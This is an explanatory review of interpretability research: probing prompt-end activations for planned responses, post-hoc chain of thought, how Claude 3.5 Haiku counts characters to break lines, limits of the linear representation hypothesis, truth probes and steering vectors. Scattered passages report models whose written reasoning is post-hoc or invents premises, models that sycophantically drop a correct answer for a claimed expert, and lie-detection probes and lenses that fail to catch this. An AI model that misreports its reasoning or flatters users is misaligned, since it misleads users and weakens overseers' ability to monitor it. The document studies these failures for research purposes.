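| Length | number of tokens in the answer | no correlation | type of question |
| Reasoning steps | number of numbered steps in a maths solution | no correlation | difficulty of the problem |
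| Character | which of four animals enters a story | 25% | setting of the story |
| Final choice | which of five options the model picks after explaining | 20% | content of the options |
| Answer confidence | whether the model's answer is correct | 50% | difficulty of the question |
| Factual consistency | whether the model's verdict on a statement is right | 50% | how well known the fact is |

Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer. Dong and colleagues trained it on 60% of the examples, used 20% to choose the best layer and probe size, and tested it on the rest. In the chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The other four properties were also predictable well above chance. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment on the chat version of Llama 3 8B, they got similar results, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every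 layer but the first. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and here guessing would score about 0.25.)

The probes also predicted the length of an answer much better than the models did when asked to estimate it in advance. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real length, and most chat models' estimates were only slightly better.

To get more data than the ends of prompts provided, Dong and colleagues also cut responses off partway, some tokens before the key information appeared, and recorded the vectors there. The scores may therefore overstate how much can be predicted from the prompt alone. A separate test on animals and answer confidence suggests that this doesn't fully explain the scores, because accuracy was already high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

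### A plan or a property of the prompt

The last vector almost surely determines the prompt, and under greedy decoding the prompt determines the response, so a powerful enough probe could predict any property of the response even if the model planned nothing. Dong and colleagues' probes were fairly simple, and their performance stopped improving at 128 hidden neurons or fewer. But a simple probe may be able to read the difficulty of a maths problem as easily as a planned number of steps.

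One control is to train a classifier on the text of the prompt alone, without the model's vectors. If it predicts the number of steps as well as the probe does, the probe may only be detecting features of the problem. Another control is to compare prompts with the same topic and difficulty that lead to different responses. Dong and colleagues mainly compared their probes with random guessing and with the models' own estimates, and neither comparison can distinguish a plan from a property of the prompt.

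Dong and colleagues tested their probes on new datasets, for example by training them on school-level maths problems and testing them on competition problems. The probes still worked, so they hadn't just learned the quirks of one dataset. But a probe that only detected how difficult a problem is would transfer in the same way. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences the response.

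Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animals. They paired prompts that led to different animals and replaced one prompt's last-position vectors, in all layers, with the other's. If these vectors held the choice of animal, the story should feature the other prompt's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

The earlier prompt positions were unchanged, so the model could still have used information about the animal from them. But the stories show little sign of planning. In one, "a small, curious fox" appears in a garage, and the words before "fox" would suit many other animals. The probe may have learned which animals usually appear in which settings.

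For Claude's couplets, by contrast, changing a few features at one position often changed both the last word and the line leading up to it. Besides the task, the two experiments used different models, and Lindsey and colleagues could choose how strongly to inject the features. Even so, a probe with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7 is not enough to show that a model has a plan.

### What writing adds to the representation

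Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* that writing a response adds a good deal to the model's representation, which suggests that the end of the prompt doesn't already hold the whole response. They gave 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia, without the images, to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine what each scene would look like. They then compared the final vectors at the prompt's tokens with those at the 128 tokens the model wrote.

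To measure how well the vectors captured the content, they used DINOv2, a separate model trained only on images. For each pair of captions i and j, they computed the dot product of the language model's vectors, Kᵢⱼ, and of the image model's vectors for the matching pictures, Lᵢⱼ. After centring both tables, and leaving out a correction for bias, the alignment is

Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Alignment is high when captions with similar vectors belong to pictures that look alike. It was 0.410 when the vectors were averaged over the tokens the model wrote and 0.184 when they were averaged over the prompt tokens.

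Individual written tokens also did better than individual prompt tokens, so the advantage doesn't come only from averaging over more positions. The average over all written tokens did better than any one of them, which suggests that the content was spread across the response. Alignment rose as the response became more specific. A typical response began with a generic preamble and repeated the prompt, then recalled relevant facts, and finally described the scene.

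The prompt's vectors may still have contained the caption despite their lower score. Wang and colleagues used the last layer, where a vector mostly reflects the next token, and using an earlier layer might have narrowed the gap. Their result shows that writing made the content easier to find in the distances between vectors, but it doesn't show whether the model used those distances.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

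Written reasoning can let a model work out something it couldn't have computed by the end of the prompt. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether this happens on four kinds of yes-or-no question, using five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their probe was the average vector at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" when the model went on to answer "yes", minus the average when it went on to answer "no".

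The table shows how well this direction predicted the final answer. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | AUC, Gemma 2 9B | AUC, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 0.988–1.000 |
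| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 0.688–0.878 |

The answer was hardest to predict for logical deduction, where reasoning helped Gemma most. For anachronisms, the AUC is too high for the probe to be detecting only the correct answer. Gemma got about 88% of these questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.88, but this probe also predicted nearly all of Gemma's mistakes.

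An answer that is predictable before the model writes its reasoning can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need the reasoning to reach their answers. But substituting mistaken reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed more than half of the answers on the anachronism task in every model.

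Adding the probe's direction to the vectors while the model wrote also changed many answers, and changed them more often than adding random perpendicular directions of the same length. The model sometimes invented a premise to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. But the researchers kept adding the direction until the end of the response, so it may have worked partly by pushing the model towards "yes" or "no" at the last step. The same method rarely changed the answers of a model trained specifically to reason.

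In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. At many points in the reasoning, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the model's vectors up to that point, interrupted the model and forced it to choose an answer, and had a second language model read the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer.

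On MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

Boppana and colleagues compared the two tests by measuring the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and that of the model that read the text. A difference near zero means that the answer became clear in the vectors and in the text at a similar rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, so even on GPQA's hard questions the answer became clear in its vectors and its text at somewhat different rates.

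The reasoning on easy questions was often unnecessary. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. Larger models in the DeepSeek-R1 family tended to settle their MMLU answers earlier, while for the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance. Models backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, though not consistently at the same point.

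These results are harder to explain by topic or difficulty than Dong and colleagues' are, because you can't tell from a question's topic or difficulty whether the correct option is A or C. A text-only control matters more when the outcome is easier to guess from the question. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can decide not to act, includes such a control. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe's AUC for the decision was 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 obtained from text alone. It reached 0.976 only at the end, when the vectors may simply have reflected what the model had already written.

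### From one word to a whole solution

"The prompt lands in an answer region" exactly describes the last layer when the answer is a single word, but when the answer is a line of verse, it describes only the first word. If the model has planned a rhyme, it can retrieve that information at later positions. Injecting "green" at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku took effect at the end of the line, whereas Jacopin's small models wrote the injected word immediately, as if it were the next token.

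The idea that a response is settled before it is written fits long solutions best when the question is easy enough for the model to answer without reasoning. Even then, a single vector may not be enough to show the answer. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, simple probes that read one position at a time performed near chance, and only probes that combined vectors from many positions worked. Cox and colleagues did find the answer in a single vector, but always at the same position, just before the reasoning began.

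Sampling also limits how much of a response is settled in advance, because the vectors at the end of the prompt are the same in every run. If a model chooses A in seven runs out of ten and C in three, these vectors can determine that A is more likely, but not which answer a particular run will give.

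## Counting characters to end a line

Many of the texts that models train on, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a newline token whenever the next word would not fit. A person can see how much room is left on a line, but a model receives only a list of token numbers, which doesn't include the length of each token or the width of the page. It has to add up token lengths it learned in training, infer the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the word it would write next. The choice between "a" and "an" also depends on a word the model has not written yet.

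In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to end a line. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

The main example is a text wrapped at 50 characters whose third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit on the line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

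| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Characters already on the line | 42 | 42 |
| Space left, out of 50 | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with the space before it | 9 | 4 |
| Length of the line with the word added | 51 | 46 |
| Correct next token | newline | "tin" |

The text doesn't include its line width. The first two lines are 49 and 47 characters long, and adding the next word would have made them 53 and 55. Any width from 49 to 52 would produce these line breaks, so the model can only estimate it. The model gave the newline a probability of 0.79.

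### A curve for the count

After layer 1, a linear probe can predict the number of characters since the last newline almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. In the first three components, the curve looks like a helix.

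The researchers first noticed the count through ten sparse features, which are directions that a separate network extracted from Haiku's activations. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. Two or three are active at a time, and their combined strengths give a position on the curve. The same vectors can therefore be described as ten overlapping directions or as one curve, and these two kinds of description were also hard to tell apart for the days of the week.

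A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts, because neighbouring counts have to stay far enough apart to survive noise and normalisation limits how long the vectors can usefully be. For a toy comparison, suppose no vector may be longer than 1. A circle has room for larger gaps than a line, and a rippled curve has room for larger gaps still. One such curve combines a circle with two others that go round two and three times as fast:

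h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) / √3

Here θ is 2.4° times the count, so that 150 characters make one full turn.

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
| Rippled curve | 6 | 0.090 |
| A perpendicular direction for each count | 150 | 1.414 |

The last arrangement separates the counts best but uses 150 dimensions. The rippled curve uses fewer, but distant counts are no longer unrelated. In the toy version, the cosine similarity of two counts falls to −0.44 when they are 30 apart, rises to about 0.02 at 53 apart, and falls again to −0.33 at 75 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rise and fall, which they call ringing, in Haiku. They showed that it appears whenever many vectors that should resemble only their neighbours have to share a few dimensions.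 Unlike Haiku's curve, which has two ends, the toy curve closes into a loop.

Two interventions suggest that Haiku uses this curve. Deleting the six dimensions in an early layer greatly increased the model's error where the next token was a newline, and had little effect elsewhere. The researchers then changed the count in the "aluminum" example by replacing an activation vector h with

h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

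where μ₄₂ is the average vector for 42 characters and μ_c the average for some other count. They did this at the last two tokens in three early layers. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Adding up the tokens

The fixed embedding of each token contains information about the token's length in characters, and attention heads in the first two layers turn these lengths into a running count. Gurnee and colleagues left out the feed-forward updates, because the heads affected the count about four times as much.

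They explain the idea with a simplified head that starts each line with all its attention on the last newline, then moves a fixed share to each new token. Suppose the share is 0.1 and the "aluminum" line has eight tokens, with lengths of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters. If the newline contributes nothing and each token contributes its length, the head outputs 0.1 × 42 = 4.2, which is proportional to the character count. After ten tokens the head has no attention left to move, so longer lines need more heads.

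Haiku's real heads are cruder, and each covers a different stretch of the line. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 40, which is about eight tokens of five characters each, and adjusts upwards if the tokens are long and downwards if they are short. In the eight-token example, the tokens average 5.25 characters, so this head would start from 40 and push the estimate slightly higher, close to the correct 42.

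The output of each of these first-layer heads lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of the outputs is curved. Five of the heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in the second layer use this first estimate as well as the token lengths, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach 0.97. Probes after the second layer are still typically off by about five characters. This part of the account rests mainly on the heads' weights and outputs, and has less direct causal evidence than the curve itself.

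### Lining up the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of a line at the newline that ends it, on a second curve much like the first. To detect that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the character count at the current token with the width at an earlier newline. An attention head can make this comparison with the dot product of its query and key.

If both numbers were lengths along one direction, the score would be their product. A line with 42 characters out of 50 would score 2,100, and one with 42 out of 100 would score 4,200, although it has much more room. On a curve, the head can instead rotate the counts so that each lines up with a slightly larger width. In the toy version, if the rotation is worth eight characters, the score for count i and width k is

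(cos x + cos 2x + cos 3x) / 3, where x = 2.4° × (k − i − 8)

The score is 1 when 8characters remain, whether the line has 42 of 50 characters or 72 of 80. It falls to 0.49 for 30 of 50, whereas a plain circle would give 0.88. The ripples therefore make the comparison sharper, and the same rotation works for every line width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this and called them boundary heads. The directions for counts and widths are at first weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices act on them, the similarity is close to 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

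One boundary head isn't enough to determine how much space is left, because its output can be similar with 5 characters left and with 17. Haiku uses about three at a time, each with a different rotation, and the sum of their outputs places each amount of remaining space at its own position on a curve in two dimensions. As before, deleting those two dimensions mostly affected newline predictions. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average vector for the true remaining space with the average for another amount changed the probability of a newline.

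Haiku's character counting is better evidence than the weekday loop that a model computes with an arrangement of vectors. Llama seems to do its calendar arithmetic with circles other than that loop, while Haiku's boundary heads work only because the character counts lie in order along a curve that can be rotated onto another curve.

### Whether the next word fits

At about 90% of its depth, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, which we can draw as the two axes of a plane. With 8 characters left, "aluminum" is at (8, 9) and "tin" is at (8, 4), counting the space before each word. The diagonal where the two numbers are equal separates words that fit from words that don't, so a single flat boundary is enough to decide whether to start a new line.

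The researchers fitted such a boundary in three dimensions using average vectors, then tested it on real text. It predicted where lines should break with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the errors come from Haiku predicting the wrong next word. In the "aluminum" example, the feature that most influenced the output became active when the next word was too long to fit. Its two largest inputs were a feature that promotes "aluminum" as the next word and one that is active near the end of the line.

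A more thorough method would move probability to the newline from every word too long to fit. Haiku doesn't seem to do this, because its predictions at the end of a line were quite different from those for the same text without line breaks. It appears to compare the remaining space mainly with the length of its most likely next word.

Gurnee and colleagues did not assemble the steps into a substitute for Haiku and compare the two, so none of these figures measures how well the whole account reproduces Haiku's behaviour. They do not know how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines, for example by taking the longest or by giving more weight to recent ones. They also did not study how it handles words of several tokens, documents whose line width changes, or uncertainty about its own count.

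### Distracting the counting heads

A good account of a mechanism should also predict where it fails. Some of the heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", a marker that programmers' tools use when listing changes to a file. Gurnee and colleagues therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths. The heads divided their attention between the newline and the marker, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

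Only a few of the 180 two-character sequences tested seriously disrupted the newline prediction, and most of those, like "@@", looked like code or separators. Sequences that drew more attention away from the newlines tended to have larger effects. "@@" also misled the model when it had to identify the shorter of two lines. These results support the claim that the counting heads measure from the last newline, but they don't test the shape of the curve.

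### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was a newline where one was due, and how well a linear probe could read the character count from its best layer.

| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe's R² |
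|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 6 | 0.363 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suggests the models differ because they saw different amounts of wrapped text in training. In all the models tested, the count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku.

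In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the lines. The principal components of almost any smooth sequence look like waves that fit its length, so this match may be an artifact of the method, and a helix in a plot is weak evidence by itself.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* provides causal evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses the helix to break lines. Removing the three dimensions that contain the helix in layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. The researchers then tried to improve the model by training it only to bring its layer-5 vectors closer to a perfect helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. For comparison, they trained another copy on the line breaks themselves.

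| Version of Llama | Fit to a perfect helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on the shape of the helix | 0.93 | 7.3 |
| Trained on the line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Original, with the helix coordinates from either trained version | not reported | 12.9 |

Training on the helix's shape removed almost half of the error, which is hard to explain if the helix has nothing to do with the task. But inserting the improved helix into the original model barely helped, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix's three dimensions. The version with the smallest error had hardly straightened its helix. Evidently a cleaner helix isn't enough to produce good line breaks, and it isn't the main thing that ordinary training improves.

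### No number words while the model wraps text

If a model is counting characters, the J-lens, which reads vectors as words, might show numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with eleven short passages. The model had to continue each passage with suitable line breaks, state the character count, or give the first letter of that count written as a word.

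The researchers also swapped the J-lens directions for all numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties, at every position. These are the results for one passage:

| Task | Positions where the lens showed numbers | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | none | breaks at about the right place | breaks at the same place |
| State the count | 20 | 46 | 65 |
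| Give the count's first letter | more than 20 | F | S |

The swap was slightly off, since an exact one would have turned 46 into 66, but it moved the answer into the right range. In the first-letter task, the numbers appear even though the model never has to write one. Across the eleven passages, the model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Number words were almost completely absent while it continued the text. The swap changed its answers to the two questions but not its line breaks.

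The unchanged line breaks add little evidence, because there is almost nothing to swap if the lens shows no numbers. The absence of numbers while the model wrapped its lines correctly is more informative. In the experiment with Spanish passages, by contrast, the lens showed the name of the language even when the task didn't require it.

Depth may be part of the reason. Haiku builds its count in the first two layers and detects the approaching boundary about a third of the way through, while the J-lens gives readable words only from about that point. The researchers don't know whether earlier layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them. Depth can't easily explain everything, though, because Haiku still represents the space left on the line near the end of the network.

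Because the lens averages over many texts, it would also tend to miss the count, whose effect depends on the line width. A count of 42 makes a newline likely when lines are 45 characters wide but unlikely when they are 100. In ordinary prose, the count almost never leads the model to write the word "forty-two".

The two Anthropic studies used different models, and neither traced the curve in Sonnet 4.5. Still, the model probably wraps text with a geometric calculation that doesn't use number words, and converts the count into words only when a task requires it. In another experiment, Claude had to count the characters in each line silently as it read. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty", along with nearby numbers such as 39, 41 and 43.

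Someone who relied on the J-lens alone would therefore find no sign of counting, even though the model counts characters in every line. The researchers warn that the J-lens could also miss harmful behaviour if training had reinforced it so much that it became automatic.

### How much work the account took

Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and activation patching and made little progress. They didn't know that the model keeps the character count separate from the line width, or that it stores the width only at newlines, and they first probed for a quantity along a single direction. They eventually learned what to look for from the sparse features, though these were confusing at first. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text they had wrapped themselves.

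The researchers could do this because, unusually, a program can label every token with its exact count and produce any number of new examples. They say that their approach takes a lot of their time and would be hard to apply to concepts with no obvious number attached.

Goodfire is working on an automatic search for such shapes. One early result, shown in *The World Inside Neural Networks*, is a curve of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Sparse features had split this curve into more than twenty pieces with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", and none of the labels referred to rhyme. No one had to specify the curve in advance, but a person still had to recognise what it represented, and the example doesn't show what the model does with it.

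## One direction that produces four behaviours

Sparse features split Goodfire's rhyme curve into more than twenty pieces because the method that finds them looks for separate directions. Steering vectors and the J-lens also treat concepts as directions. All three assume the linear representation hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues list first among the field's core hypotheses. The loop of weekdays already fits the hypothesis badly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), John Hewitt of Columbia University challenges it more directly with a single direction that produces four different behaviours depending on the vector's length.

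### Three claims in one formula

The hypothesis describes an activation vector as a sum of a few concept vectors:

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₖcₖ

Each c is a vector of length one that stands for a concept, each a is a positive number, and k is far smaller than the number of concepts the model represents. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (2026), Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues give the example of "Paris", whose vector might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art" but is unlikely to contain "baseball". The J-space has the same form, with J-lens vectors as the concept vectors.

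The formula combines three claims. A concept is a direction. Its strength is the length along that direction, so a vector with 4 units of "France" is more about France than one with 2. Concepts combine by addition, so "France" contributes the same vector whatever else is present. Chris Olah of Anthropic calls the second claim "intensity as scaling" and the third "composition as addition".

If all the concept vectors were perpendicular, the dot product of h with c₁ would be exactly a₁. But a model of width 4,096 can have only 4,096 perpendicular directions and probably needs to represent many more concepts, so the hypothesis requires only that the vectors be nearly perpendicular, an arrangement known as superposition. If the vectors for "France" and "baseball" have a dot product of 0.05, then 4 units of "France" in h add 0.2 to its dot product with the "baseball" vector, which is small enough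 to ignore.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier essay by Smith in separating two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak version holds that some are. The strong version is almost certainly false. The weekday circle is one counterexample, and another is that some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence store token positions in concentric layers. The weak version is too easy to satisfy, because a single example makes it true and no counterexample can refute it.

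When a linear probe fails, researchers may have chosen the wrong concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%, because the model represents the board from the point of view of the player about to move.

### From word pairs to a formal definition

The idea first became popular with word embeddings. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Adding one "male to female" vector to "king" should therefore give a vector close to "queen". To complete an analogy of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", a program computes b − a + c and picks the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result. With GloVe embeddings, this reportedly gave the right word 75% of the time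 on the usual tests. On a larger test with more kinds of relation, accuracy fell below 30%.

Park, Choe and Veitch later gave the hypothesis a formal definition for concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female. Lee and colleagues divide it into three statements:

- The differences between the two members of each pair share one subspace.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a steering vector can change the concept.

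Park, Choe and Veitch showed that the three fit together if you measure angles in a suitable way. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found directions for gender, for translation from English to French, and for the step from a country to its capital, but not for the relation between a thing and its parts. The theory covers only the last layer, so it doesn't support claims about the middle of a network. It also needs pairs of opposites, so it doesn't cover a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. Anthropic found a feature for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

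### Directions for true and false

Truth is a better test than gender or capitals because it doesn't belong to any particular word. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones using Llama's vectors, and that a probe trained on one topic also worked on others.

The wording of the statements doesn't explain this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on short word sequences from the same statements instead of activation vectors, and they did little better than chance on most of the datasets. The results are less clear when the relation is reversed. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the numbers that make one kind true make the other false. The original probes got 7% right in Llama-2-13B, hardly better than the wording classifier, and 55% in Llama-2-70B,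 which is much better but still close to guessing.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on statements that vary in how much work they take to check.

| What the model has to check | Example | Where a truth direction appears |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | early to middle layers |
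| One fact with "not" | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | early to middle layers |
| A count over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." | late layers, less accurate |
| One sum | "37 + 15 = 52." | late layers |

A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On statements with "not", the same probe had an AUC near 0 between layers 4 and 10, so it consistently classified true statements as false and false ones as true. From the middle layers on, it worked for both kinds of statement.

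Let m be 1 if the city and country in a statement match and −1 if they don't, and let n be 1 if the statement lacks "not" and −1 if it contains it. The statement is true when m × n = 1. A probe trained only on statements without "not" can succeed by measuring m, but it will then get every negated statement wrong. No weighted sum of m and n separates true from false statements across both kinds, so a linear probe can do this only if the model has already combined m and n. Consistent with this, at layer 7 a direction that flips with "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and one that doesn't flip explained about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the direction that doesn't flip explained more.

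Transfer fails when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. A probe trained on statements that only require checking two facts, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the vectors did contain a truth direction for those lists, but a different one. Probes trained on expressions with two operations also did badly on expressions with three.

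The directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the question, but arithmetic probes transferred better to facts about cities. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the failures, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

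The results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, are more relevant to lie detection. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked on the other four. But the probes were barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed on statements made after an instruction to play a dishonest person. In that setting, a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the instruction.

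A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset fails to find it, but that doesn't quite follow. Suppose true and false facts differ only along one axis, and honest and sycophantic answers differ only along another. A probe along the diagonal between the axes would classify both correctly, even though the two kinds of truth have no axis in common.

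They also report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The measure gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary more, and it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. One of the probes was trained on the same kind of data and is nearly always right, so it isn't surprising that the other does well when their scores agree.

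Steering the model along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while steering it along the general direction made it slightly worse. So the direction that best detects falsehood across many topics is probably not one the model uses to produce true answers.

### One vector at four lengths

Hewitt tests steering directly on widely used language models. In the first experiment, adding a multiple of a single vector v to the activations makes the model perform one of four different tasks, depending on which of four numbers, α₁ to α₄, multiplies v. In the second experiment, v₁ steers the model towards one task and v₂ towards another, but v₁ + v₂ steers it towards an unrelated third task.

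One of the four tasks in the first experiment is to write with negative sentiment. For example, the prompt might ask for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Another language model judges whether the response is negative. Hewitt chose negative rather than positive sentiment because ordinary responses already tend to be slightly positive.

Hewitt chooses the behaviour each vector should produce, then finds the vector by gradient descent. Most steering vectors are instead averages over prompts. The training objective has a likelihood term, which is higher when the vector makes the wanted responses more probable, and a KL penalty. Such a penalty normally keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original ones.

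The first result contradicts the idea that a vector's length sets the strength of a behaviour, because a longer v would then produce more of the same behaviour. The second contradicts the idea that adding two vectors produces both behaviours together.

How much this reveals about the model's concepts depends on how concepts lead to behaviour. Suppose a vector contains different amounts of four languages, and the model writes in whichever language has the highest score. English's score stays at 0.

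| Strength α | French: α − 1 | German: 2α − 3 | Spanish: 3α − 6 | Italian: 4α − 10 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −4 | French |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | German |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Spanish |
| 4.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | Italian |

Here every score rises in a straight line, as the hypothesis requires, yet one direction produces four behaviours because the vector crosses four regions in turn as it gets longer. This works only because a reply can't easily be in two languages at once. But a negative tone can go with almost any other property of a text, so if the scores kept rising, a response that is negative at one strength should stay negative at higher ones. Hewitt reports instead that each strength steers only for its own task, which suggests that some part of the network responds only to a middle range of vector lengths.

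Ordinary neurons can do this. The combination

max(0, α − 1) − 2 max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3)

is 0 up to α = 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, returns to 0 at α = 3 and stays there. Normalisation also bends the relation between length and strength. Suppose h has length 5 and v has length 1 and is perpendicular to it. After normalisation, v accounts for 0.71 of the combined vector's length at α = 5 and 0.995 at α = 50, so a tenfold increase in α raises its strength only 1.4 times.

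The second experiment is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because addition alone could explain it. Suppose a behaviour appears only when its strength is above 2.5. If v₁ changes the strengths of three behaviours by (3, −3, 2) and v₂ by (−3, 3, 2), each vector produces one behaviour. Their sum is (0, 0, 4), which produces only the third. The concepts add exactly as the hypothesis predicts, but someone who had named each vector after the behaviour it produced would wrongly expect the sum to produce the first two.

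People who use steering vectors usually name them this way, so both results matter to them. A vector's effect at one strength is poor evidence of its effect at another strength or in combination with a second vector. Changing the strength sometimes has the expected effect. For example, doubling it made more of the J-lens swaps in Claude succeed, but that result covers only a small range of strengths, and only an experiment could have shown it.

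### Whether the vectors are natural

One objection is that gradient descent can adjust a vector's thousands of entries in many ways to produce all four behaviours. Adding the resulting vector may produce activations that no real text would, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it represents concepts in ordinary use.

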